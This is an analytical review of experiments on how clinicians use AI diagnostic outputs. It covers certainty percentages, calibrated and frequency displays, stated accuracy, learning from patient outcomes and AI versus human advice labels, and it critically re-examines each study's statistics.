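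An AI system can list possible diagnoses with a guarantee about how often the list includes the correct one. The developer runs the model on past patients with confirmed diagnoses and chooses a cut-off so that the model gives the correct diagnosis a higher probability than this in 90 per cent of them. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability above the cut-off. If new patients resemble the past ones, about 90 per cent of the lists contain the correct diagnosis.

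That figure is an average over all the lists. Suppose 60 of 100 patients each receive a single diagnosis, and 51 of these diagnoses are correct. The other 40 patients each receive a longer list, and 39 of these lists include the correct diagnosis. The system meets its 90 per cent target, but only 85 per cent of the single diagnoses are correct. A doctor who was 90 per cent confident in them would be overconfident.

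A percentage can't replace a warning that a case is unusual, because a model that can only answer "benign" or "malignant" has to divide 100 per cent between those two answers even if the image shows something else. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, used a model's probability as its displayed certainty. They justified this on the grounds that their study excluded images unlike the training data, which a hospital can't do in advance.

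### Percentages beside breast ultrasound diagnoses

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested percentages with 28 health professionals in the United States, about 60 per cent of them radiologists. The participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without AI, and then ten in each of four stages, always in this order:

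1. The AI's diagnosis alone.
2. The diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options.
3. The same, with the suspected tumour's location marked on the image.
4. The same, with areas of high and low certainty marked within that location.

The model's overall accuracy was 81 per cent. For each image in the AI stages, participants rated their trust in the system and their agreement with its suggestion on five-point scales. Those who disagreed then gave their own diagnosis.

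Rezaeian and colleagues classed an output as high-certainty if its top probability was at least 90 per cent, and as low-certainty otherwise. They compared both groups with the first AI stage, which showed no percentages. The p-value in brackets is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

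| Measure | Average without percentages | Change with low certainty | Change with high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.03 | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement | 3.22 | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
| Accuracy | 73.8% | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |
| Diagnosis time (study's units) | 0.260 | +0.131 (p = 0.009) | −0.012 (p = 0.818) |

Participants trusted low-certainty outputs less, agreed with them less and took longer over them. When certainty was high, trust rose by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, which chance could easily explain. The results therefore don't support the statement in Rezaeian and colleagues' abstract that high certainty "substantially increased trust".

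The abstract adds that high certainty led to over-reliance and so reduced accuracy. This claim rests on the fall of 1.5 points, but the accuracy figures look wrong because that fall is significant while a fall of 8.7 points in the same analysis is not. A standard error, which measures the precision of an estimate, can be calculated from a coefficient and its p-value. For trust, the standard errors calculated this way are 0.072 with low certainty and 0.075 with high certainty, and the pairs for agreement and time are similarly close. For accuracy, they are about 0.21 and 0.006.

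A misprint seems likely, because exchanging the two p-values would bring both standard errors to about 0.04. But exchanging the two coefficients would do the same and lead to the opposite conclusion. Either low certainty went with a significant fall of 8.7 points in accuracy, or high certainty did. Until Rezaeian and colleagues clarify the figures, the accuracy result is weak evidence.

The fixed order is a problem for the other results too, because participants had already judged 20 images before they saw their first percentage. By then they may have been more practised, more tired, or warier of the tool because they had noticed its mistakes. In two of the three stages with percentages, the tool also marked the tumour's location, so the analysis does not separate the effect of the percentage from that of the marking.

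The difficulty of the image may matter even more. Images for which a model reports low certainty are often hard for people too, so a doctor may hesitate and disagree whether or not the screen shows "63 per cent". To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the percentage, a study would have to compare the same images with and without percentages.

Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that displayed certainty raised stress. Stress rose significantly only in the third AI stage, which added the tumour's location (0.393 points, p = 0.015). In the second stage, which added only the probabilities, it rose by 0.214 points (p = 0.185).

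### The same skin images with and without displayed certainty

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the right comparison. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in three phases. The clinicians worked without AI in the first phase and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw an explanation of the diagnosis and whether the model was certain of it. For each image in the second and third phases, they rated their confidence in their own decision and their trust in the AI's.

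Because the images in these two phases were the same, Chanda and colleagues could check whether clinicians already felt surer about the high-certainty images before anyone told them which ones these were:

| Average rating | High-certainty outputs | Low-certainty outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision confidence, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 | 0.07 |
| Decision confidence, certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 | 0.13 |
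| Trust, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 | 0.07 |
| Trust, certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 | −0.01 |

The confidence gap of 0.13 was statistically significant (p = 0.039) and the gap of 0.07 was not (p = 0.319), but this does not show that the display changed the gap. For that, the change itself, which was 0.06, would have to be significant. If the four averages were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 0.12. It is probably smaller, because the same clinicians rated the same images twice, but it would have to be about 0.03 or less for the change to be significant. The significance tests also treated all 1,714 readings as independent, although each clinician contributed several.

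Decision confidence also rose on the low-certainty images, from 7.47 to 7.69. A sign that the model is unsure should lower a clinician's confidence or leave it unchanged. The explanations shown in the same phase may have outweighed any such effect, or the clinicians may have felt surer because they were seeing the images again. Their accuracy hardly changed (72.3 per cent in the second phase and 73.2 per cent in the third), so little of the extra confidence was warranted.

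Chanda and colleagues report that decision confidence rose by 12 per cent overall, which overstates the change. The averages in the table rose from about 7.5 to 7.8, or by 3.5 per cent. The higher figure is probably an average of the percentage change in each reading. Under that method, a move from 2 to 4 counts as a rise of 100 per cent, but the reverse counts as a fall of only 50 per cent.

Trust varied far more with whether the clinician agreed with the AI than with the certainty the AI displayed. Across both phases, trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.80 when it did not. Dermatologists can see the lesion for themselves, so many probably judged the AI by whether it confirmed what they saw, though some may have agreed because they trusted the output.

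### When a display raises trust

In two smaller studies, displayed certainty appeared to have a larger effect on trust. The question is whether the system deserved it.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, built a model that outlines infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine. To find out where the outline was unreliable, they ran the model many times on each scan while randomly switching off parts of it, and combined 150 predictions for every pixel. If p is the average probability that a pixel belongs to the infected area, the uncertainty at that pixel is its entropy:

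Uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. It appears as a heat map over the scan, and it tracked the model's errors. In the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty, 2.1 per cent of pixels were wrong, compared with 18.4 per cent in the third with the highest.

Nine doctors each judged 30 outlines, half with the heat map and half without. Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 without the map and 3.8 with it. The difference was 0.9 points among the three residents and 0.4 among the three most senior doctors. With only three doctors in each group, individual temperament could explain that gap.

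Duan and colleagues chose ten high-quality, ten medium-quality and ten low-quality outlines, so they could have tested whether the map raised trust in the good ones and lowered it in the poor ones, but they report only the overall averages. The average rise of 0.6 points could come from a rise of 0.6 for every outline, or from a rise of 1.2 for the 20 better outlines and a fall of 0.6 for the ten worst. Only the second pattern would mean that doctors had learned which outlines to trust.

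The heat map flagged the faulty region in four of the five clearest failures. These five would have been the best cases to examine, but Duan and colleagues do not report how much the doctors trusted those outlines, or whether anyone noticed the fault in the fifth.

Two other results are somewhat concerning. Doctors rated the quality of the outlines higher with the heat map (3.7 against 3.4), even though the map doesn't change the outline. They also spent less time on each case (38.6 seconds instead of 45.2). The time saved is a benefit if they used the map to go straight to the doubtful regions, but not if it only reassured them. Duan and colleagues suggest that low-uncertainty cases could go on to automated measurement without a senior doctor's review, but by their figures, about one in ten of those cases would have an unreliable outline.

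Jungmann and colleagues recorded what doctors did with the advice, but they studied only four radiologists. The radiologists classified 200 breast lesions, all graded BI-RADS 4 (suspicious), as benign or malignant. They first read the images without AI, then saw a heat map of the regions that had most influenced the model, and then saw its prediction with a percentage. The correct answers came from biopsies.

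Radiologists' accuracy was 75.0 per cent without AI, 75.3 per cent with the heat map, and 77.8 per cent once the prediction and percentage appeared. When radiologists changed an answer after seeing only the heat map, 55 per cent of the changes were wrong, compared with 37 per cent after they saw the prediction and percentage. Trust in the full display was therefore justified to some extent, since it led to more corrections than new errors.

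All four radiologists said that the model's certainty affected their trust, and that a certainty of 70 to 80 per cent with a plausible heat map led them to revise an answer. But they always saw the prediction and the percentage together, so the prediction alone might have produced the whole improvement. People's reports of what changed their minds are also not very reliable.

### Does calibration change behaviour?

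If clinicians act on the percentages an AI displays, those percentages should be accurate. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested whether people respond differently when the percentages are accurate. Their 50 participants were lay people untrained in skin cancer diagnosis, so the results are only a point of comparison for clinicians.

Participants judged 15 images of skin lesions, saw the AI's answer and judged again. The AI was right about 12 of the 15. Cao and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

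- The AI's answer with no figure.
- The answer with the model's raw percentage, which averaged 88 per cent.
- The answer with a calibrated percentage, which averaged 80 per cent.
- The answer with the calibrated figure in the form of a frequency. For a calibrated 72 per cent, it stated that out of 100 similar images the AI would call 72 benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be benign.

If people use displayed certainty, they should switch to the AI's answer more often when the model is surer. Cao and colleagues tested this in the cases where the participant had first disagreed with the AI. They also counted how often participants switched to an answer that was wrong:

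| Display | Did switching rise with the model's certainty? | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Calibrating the percentage made no detectable difference to either result. This may be because calibration changed the percentages by only about eight points on average, and because it usually keeps outputs in the same order, so a wrong output that had the highest percentage before calibration still has the highest afterwards. The AI's three mistakes in this experiment had raw percentages of 94, 82 and 64. No uniform correction could have marked the 94% mistake as doubtful without also marking many correct answers as doubtful.

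Only the frequency display led people to follow the AI more when it was more certain. When people and the AI had made the same mistake, people's confidence in their decision fell by 2.5 points out of 100 with the frequency display, but rose by 10 points with the raw percentage and by 13 points with no figure.

Cao and colleagues credit the frequency format, because earlier research found that people understand frequencies more easily than probabilities. But their display also changed the numbers. A calibrated certainty of 72 per cent would normally mean that 72 of 100 such images are benign, whereas the display squared the proportion and showed 51. Squaring spreads the values out, so 60 and 95 per cent become 36 and 90 out of 100. Participants may have responded to the wider spread or the lower numbers rather than to the format. Testing a display that read "72 out of 100 images like this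 are benign" would separate the effect of the format from that of the changed numbers.

None of the displays reduced over-reliance, but with about 20 decisions in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. The participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They were right 53 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's answer, so they had no good alternative to following it when the displayed certainty was low. Dermatologists can rely on their own knowledge, so they might make better use of a calibrated figure.

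### Combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's own

Agarwal and colleagues studied what experts do with probabilities in much more depth. Their experiment, first reported in 2023, involved 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists read X-rays in four conditions: alone, with an AI model's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists each judged 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray.

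Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five specialists as the standard. By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4 per cent.

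The average combined two opposite effects. The AI's advice brought radiologists closer to the specialists' opinion when it put the probability of a condition close to zero, but they did worse with the advice than without it when the probability was in the middle of the scale. The advice also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the condition was absent.

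A perfectly rational reader could not be worse off on average for having extra information, because she could always give it no weight. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the radiologists' estimates to this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A reader who follows Bayes' theorem gives the AI's output (b) and her own reading (d) a weight of 1 each, and uses a likelihood ratio that includes only what the AI adds to what she has already seen. The radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than their own reading (b was lower than d, which was close to 1). They also neglected the overlap between the two.

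Giving the evidence too little weight would not have made the radiologists' decisions worse. A radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so any change in her decision is to the one a rational reader would make. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, which can have a larger effect than the underweighting.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied one patient's X-ray also puts that patient's chance at 10 per cent. The AI displays 40 per cent. For a typical patient, that output has a likelihood ratio of 6, enough to raise 10 per cent to 40. But the model has mostly reacted to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already noticed and dismissed, so she should use a ratio of only 1.5, which raises her estimate to 14 per cent. If she doesn't account for this overlap but gives the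 AI half weight, she multiplies her odds by the square root of 6, or about 2.4, and arrives at 21 per cent. If she orders a further scan for any risk above 20 per cent, she would then order an unnecessary one.

The example also shows why a middling percentage can mislead. The model's figure of 40 per cent is four times the usual rate of the condition, so it raises the clinician's estimate, but a reader might take it as uninformative.

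The radiologists made these errors even though, before they began, they had seen the AI's output for 50 example patients, read about its performance and learned that it used only the X-ray. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. However, none of them received feedback on their cases during the experiment, so they might learn to combine the two sources better with experience.

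Agarwal and colleagues compared displaying the AI's probabilities with using no AI, so their experiment doesn't show that displaying probabilities is worse than displaying plain answers. An AI that answered only "yes" or "no" might have misled the radiologists more.

### Withholding uncertain predictions

If uncertain predictions do harm, it might be better not to show them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and how radiologists had behaved. The best choice was usually the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and rarely the radiologist with the AI's help. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist with AI would have been the best choice in many more cases.

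This supports abstention only indirectly. In the experiment, whether a radiologist saw the AI's prediction was random, so a missing prediction carried no information about the patient. In a clinic where the system gives no prediction whenever it is unsure, doctors would soon learn that a missing prediction marks a hard case. They might look more carefully, or they might read the missing alert as an all-clear, as Nix and colleagues' interviewees feared. Finding out which happens would require an experiment in which the system abstains when it is unsure.

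Abstention also makes a system look more accurate. Suppose a tool is right about 850 of 1,000 patients, or 85 per cent. If it withholds its 200 least certain answers, of which 120 were correct, it is right about 730 of the remaining 800, or 91 per cent. The model is no better, and the doctor now faces the 200 hardest patients without help. If she is right about 130 of them, she does better than the AI would have, and withholding its answers was worthwhile by that measure. But if she would have been right about 140 with the AI's uncertain answers in front of her, withholding them was a mistake.

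The reason a model gives no result also matters. A faint shadow may be hard for both the doctor and the model to interpret, and the sensible response is often another test. A metal implant may make a scan hard for the model to interpret but not for an experienced radiologist, who should then rely on her own reading. Unlike "no result", a warning that the case is unusual distinguishes the two situations.

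The studies of tuberculosis and breast lesions could not test such a warning because of the patients they left out. Duan and colleagues removed 34 patients whose scans had severe metal artefacts and 18 whose marked lesions were tiny. Jungmann and colleagues used only images that resembled the training data. Doctors in both studies therefore saw the AI's stated certainty mostly on the kinds of images where it was most likely to be reliable.

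## Experiments on stated accuracy, track record and source

A percentage beside a diagnosis applies only to that diagnosis. How much a clinician believes the diagnosis also depends on what she knows about the system that produced it. She may have read the system's stated accuracy, such as "90 per cent accurate" in a brochure, and she may know its track record from seeing it succeed and fail on earlier patients. She usually also knows whether the advice comes from an AI system or another doctor.

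### How much one error should count

A published figure often rests on hundreds or thousands of patients, and a clinician's own experience on far fewer. Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine them. Suppose a doctor knows nothing about a tool and regards every level of accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After she has seen it give r right answers and w wrong ones, her estimate should be:

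Expected accuracy = (r + 1) ÷ (r + w + 2)

After four right answers, a doctor who knows little else about the tool should expect it to be right 83 per cent of the time. One error lowers this to 71 per cent and a second to 63. But if she has also read that the tool was right about 900 of 1,000 similar patients, she can add those results to her own, and her estimate stays at about 90 per cent even after the two errors. A sharp loss of confidence after one mistake is therefore reasonable if she knows little about the tool, but not if she has good reason to believe the published figure.

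A clinician may have grounds to doubt a tool's stated accuracy, because her hospital's patients and scanners may differ from those in the developer's test. Her own cases then deserve more weight, but she needs many of them to judge the tool's accuracy. If a tool with a stated accuracy of 90 per cent is right only 80 per cent of the time at her hospital, there is still about a one in five chance that it will make no more than two errors in her first 20 cases, and two is the number she would expect if the stated accuracy were correct.

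The formula does not include the order of the errors. As long as the tool stays the same, a mistake on the first patient should reduce confidence in it no more than a mistake on the twentieth. If the manufacturer updates the software, recent errors should count more than older ones.

### Performance figures beside a strep throat diagnosis

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) showed performance figures to clinicians who treat patients remotely. The 121 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. For each of eight patients, they read a short description, looked at a smartphone photograph of the throat, and decided whether the patient had strep throat.

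For the first four patients, they saw the Modified Centor score, a familiar rule that estimates the probability of strep throat from age, symptoms and signs. For the other four, they saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI. Gomez and colleagues randomly assigned each clinician to one of three displays to accompany it:

- The AI's sensitivity and specificity, and the shares of its positive and negative results that were correct, next to the same figures for a rapid strep test.
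- A bar chart of how much each of four signs, such as pus or redness, had contributed to the diagnosis.
- Photographs of similar throats with the same diagnosis, and of others with the opposite one.

After each case, the clinicians rated their trust in the tool:

| Support | Trust (out of 7) | Agreement with the advice | Patients without strep sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 4.95 | 42% | 30% |
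| AI with performance figures | 4.65 | 69% | 45% |
| AI with bar chart | 4.62 | 63% | 51% |
| AI with similar cases | 4.82 | 76% | 40% |

When the AI came with performance figures, clinicians trusted it significantly less than the Centor score but agreed with the AI far more often. Gomez and colleagues concluded that the AI could influence clinicians who consciously distrusted it.

The agreement figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The AI's advice was "positive" or "negative", but the Centor score gave a probability of 11 to 17 per cent for patients who had strep throat and 5 to 10 per cent for those who did not. Gomez and colleagues counted the higher range as advice to diagnose strep throat. A clinician who took "11 to 17 per cent" at face value would conclude that the patient probably did not have strep throat, and they would count that as disagreeing with the score.

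The two stages also used different patients. In the Centor stage, clinicians diagnosed strep throat in 10 per cent of the patients who had it and in 25 per cent of those who did not, so some of the photographs in that stage were probably misleading. Easier photographs in the second stage could have raised agreement with the AI, because the AI was right about every patient.

The extra tests are more consistent with the lower trust. Clinicians who saw the AI's performance figures asked for a confirmatory test in 45 per cent of cases without strep throat, compared with 30 per cent when they used the Centor score. They may have agreed with the AI's diagnosis but not felt sure enough to act on it without a test.

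The experiment does not isolate the effect of the performance figures, because every group that saw the AI's diagnosis also saw additional information. The three AI groups did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.590) or in testing (p = 0.387). Clinicians trusted an unfamiliar AI with good performance figures somewhat less than a rule they already knew, but they might have trusted the AI even less without the figures.

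*Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* (Glick, Clayton and colleagues, 2022) reports a small experiment in which 41 dental students looked for bone loss between the roots of five teeth on X-rays. Twenty of them also saw an AI's markings and read that it was 80 per cent accurate, which was true for these five teeth. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence rose from 3.25 to 3.30 in the group with AI and from 3.19 to 3.29 in the group without it, so the AI had no visible effect on the students' confidence.

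The AI did affect students' answers on the one tooth it had marked wrongly, as students with the AI were significantly more likely to report bone loss there. Glick and colleagues suggest that the 80 per cent figure may have lowered trust and so held confidence down. This is possible, but every student who saw the AI's markings also read the figure, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

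### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison group, but its participants were lay people. They were 272 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and they judged from details such as age, education and working hours whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more and learned after every answer whether it was correct. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

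One group worked without AI, and a second saw only the AI's answer. A third saw the answer and also read at the start that the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. A fourth saw the AI's certainty about each answer. The fifth saw both the overall figure of 80 per cent and the AI's accuracy for similar people, such as 82.5 per cent, with every answer.

Behzad and colleagues calculated the accuracy for similar people by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the display showed the share of each group that the first model had classified correctly. A hospital could similarly report, for example, that a pneumonia tool was correct for 95 per cent of patients with two complete lungs but only 60 per cent of those with a missing lobe.

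| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and certainty | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy made participants follow it more, but hardly improved their scores. Compared with the group that saw only the answer, their odds of following the AI were about 32 per cent higher when it was right and 33 per cent higher when it was wrong, although the second increase was not statistically significant. An overall figure gives people a reason to follow the AI more often, but because it is the same for every case, it doesn't help them decide when to follow it.

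In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang and four co-authors (2026) applied these results to physicians. They argue that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions but that information about similar past cases did. The data support the first claim better than the second. Participants who saw the accuracy on similar cases scored significantly higher than those without AI. But their advantage over those who saw only the AI's answer was 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so it could be due to chance. The group that saw an ordinary certainty percentage did at least as well.

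Wang and co-authors also write that the information on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". Behzad and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. When the AI was wrong but the figure for similar people was high, participants who saw that figure were significantly more likely to follow the AI than those who saw only its answer. They followed it slightly less often than the group that saw certainty percentages, but not significantly so. When the AI was wrong and the figure was low, they followed it less often than the answer-only group, so the display worked as intended in those cases.

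Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four came with a reassuring figure and four with a warning. The display would probably help more if a real system's figures flagged seven mistakes in eight, and it could do harm if they flagged only one in eight.

Clinicians might also use such figures better than lay people, since a doctor can often see why a patient with a missing lobe is difficult for a tool. But hospitals have the fewest past results for rare patients. If a tool was right about six of ten earlier patients with a missing lobe, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

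### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A clinician with no performance figures for a system could still learn its accuracy by watching what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors.

The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI system had classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

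The AI's classification was worthless, because both groups responded identically to the drug. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so Vinas and colleagues took the difference, 50, as the correct rating for both groups. In the second, 70 per cent recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
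|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, doctors treated more of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and afterwards believed the drug worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

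The doctors' own decisions made the false classification look true. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a doctor would treat about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 65 per cent of the first group would then recover, and 48 per cent of the second. A doctor who noticed only that more of the "high sensitivity" patients recovered would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from how many patients in each group received the drug. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

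This cannot explain the second experiment, where the drug had no effect and 70 per cent of both groups recovered. But doctors would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment in the "high sensitivity" group and 8 in the other, and they may have judged the drug by the number of recoveries rather than the rate. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the drug to more patients in a group tended to rate it as more effective for that group.

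After the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked the doctors how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", although the classification carried no information. Doctors with a more positive attitude to AI in general tended to give higher ratings, so the ratings partly reflected opinions they probably held before the first patient. The ratings did not predict how differently a doctor treated the two groups. The second experiment left the question out. Neither experiment asked it before the first patient, so the doctors' confidence in the AI may have fallen during the task, but not far enough.

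One doctor's 60 patients are fairly weak evidence. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the two recovery rates would differ by more than 10 percentage points about half the time by chance. A doctor who began with some faith in the classification could therefore reasonably keep part of it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers had also invented the disease and the drug, so the doctors had no medical knowledge to challenge the AI with. But the evidence in the second experiment did not support the belief that the drug worked, and doctors still rated it 67.6 for the "high sensitivity" patients.

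The experiments also cannot show that the doctors deferred to the classification because it came from an AI, since no group saw the same labels attributed to a specialist or a laboratory test. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among internet users, whose instructions did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based.

### Trust before and after a visible error

Doctors in the drug experiments had to work out the AI's accuracy from patients' recoveries. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) made this much easier by telling participants after every case whether the AI had been right.

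Choudhury and colleagues recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of patients with common complaints, from one of two series. Each description came with a diagnosis and recommendation that a language model had drafted and a physician had reviewed. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was correct, and gained or lost points. The researchers averaged the three ratings. Because this average concerns a single recommendation, it is closer to confidence in the advice than to general trust.

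Both series began with four correct recommendations followed by two incorrect ones, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were wrong in total. In the first series, average trust rose from 5.04 on the first case to 5.38 on the fourth, then fell to 3.56 on the fifth, when the recommendation was first wrong. In the second series, it fell from 4.80 on the first case to 3.54 on the fifth.

Participants gave their ratings before they learned that the fifth recommendation was wrong, and the AI had been right every time until then, so this fall was not a reaction to a known error. Many of them must have found the recommendation implausible or the case unusually hard, but 28 of the 68 still accepted it.

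Over the whole experiment, trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjusting for other differences. Participants accepted about 84 per cent of the correct recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. They made the right choice in 66 per cent of cases; they would have been right in 48 per cent if they had accepted every recommendation and 52 per cent if they had rejected every one. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still accepted many of the AI's mistakes, although by the later cases they had seen it fail repeatedly.

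The gap between ratings and decisions is a reason for caution about studies that use ratings alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare. Of the 57 that explicitly measured trust, 41 relied primarily on participants' self-reports. A general questionnaire may also predict little about trust in specific recommendations. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, trust in AI before the first case had no clear association with trust in the individual recommendations, although participants who had said they would like to use AI in their practice gave higher ratings.

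Participants trusted recommendations less when they found the case difficult. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was also smaller in difficult cases, and larger among participants with more than ten years' experience. If this holds up, trusting all recommendations less in difficult cases is a poor substitute for recognising the wrong ones. The sample was small and the analysis tested several such interactions, so the findings need to be replicated.

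In the first series, trust fell by 0.056 points per case as the errors accumulated, or about 1.1 points between the first case and the last. In the second, it did not fall. The two series contained different patients, and some of the errors came at different points after the eighth case. The second also had a time limit of 45 seconds, and Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 cases with no recorded decision as rejections. Any of these differences might explain the different trends.

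Participants at least showed no lasting refusal to use the AI. On the seventeenth case, when both series returned to a correct recommendation after an error, 53 of the 68 participants (78 per cent) accepted it, which is only slightly below the average for correct recommendations. However, accepting a plausible recommendation does not require trust in the AI, because a nurse who recognises the right diagnosis can agree with it anyway.

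When a participant's trust rating was one point higher on one case, their rating on the next tended to be about 0.27 points higher. This may be because clinicians carry an impression of the AI from case to case, or because some people give higher ratings than others. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

Their experiment also doesn't show whether early errors reduce trust more than late ones, because all participants saw the first error at the same point. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of clinicians the same cases and the same number of errors, with the errors near the beginning for one group and near the end for the other.

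Choudhury and colleagues cite research on how trust changes with repeated use of AI and automation. Kahr and colleagues found that trust grew as people repeatedly received accurate advice, and Yang and colleagues found that people reacted especially strongly to failures. In experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust was hard to rebuild after people had used a poorly performing system, and it sometimes fell even as reliability improved. By the simple formula for expected accuracy, people who have seen many errors should regain confidence slowly. But if their trust falls while a system is improving, this suggests that they are judging it by something other than its results.

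### The same advice with an AI or a human label

Researchers can test whether the source of advice matters by giving clinicians identical advice and changing only its stated source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* with 223 physicians in the United States and Canada, of whom 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine.

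Each physician diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Half the physicians read that the suggestions came from CHEST-AI, an AI model, and half that they came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the adviser performed on a par with experts. All the suggestions were correct. Gaube and colleagues analysed six of the eight cases.

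Radiologists who thought the advice came from an AI were more confident in their own final diagnosis, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. Among the other physicians, the difference was 0.06 points. In the main analysis, which combined both groups, the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.056).

For the radiologists alone, Gaube and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001, which is probably too small. Each radiologist saw only one label, so the comparison is between two groups of about 53 people, regardless of how many cases each person rated. If radiologists' ratings varied about as much as those of the whole sample, the p-value would be nearer 0.01 or 0.02. The result is still worth taking seriously, but it needs repeating because it comes from one of several subgroup comparisons.

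The label barely affected how physicians rated the quality of the advice. Radiologists rated it 0.02 points higher with the AI label, and the other physicians 0.04 points lower. Physicians agreed with the correct advice somewhat more often when it carried the AI label, by about 3 percentage points among radiologists and 4 among the others, but neither difference was significant on its own. The radiologists' extra confidence was therefore justified by at most a small gain in accuracy.

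Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may assume an AI examines an X-ray differently from a person. If so, its agreement would seem to them a more independent check than a colleague's. But an AI may make some of the same errors as a radiologist, and in this experiment only the label differed.

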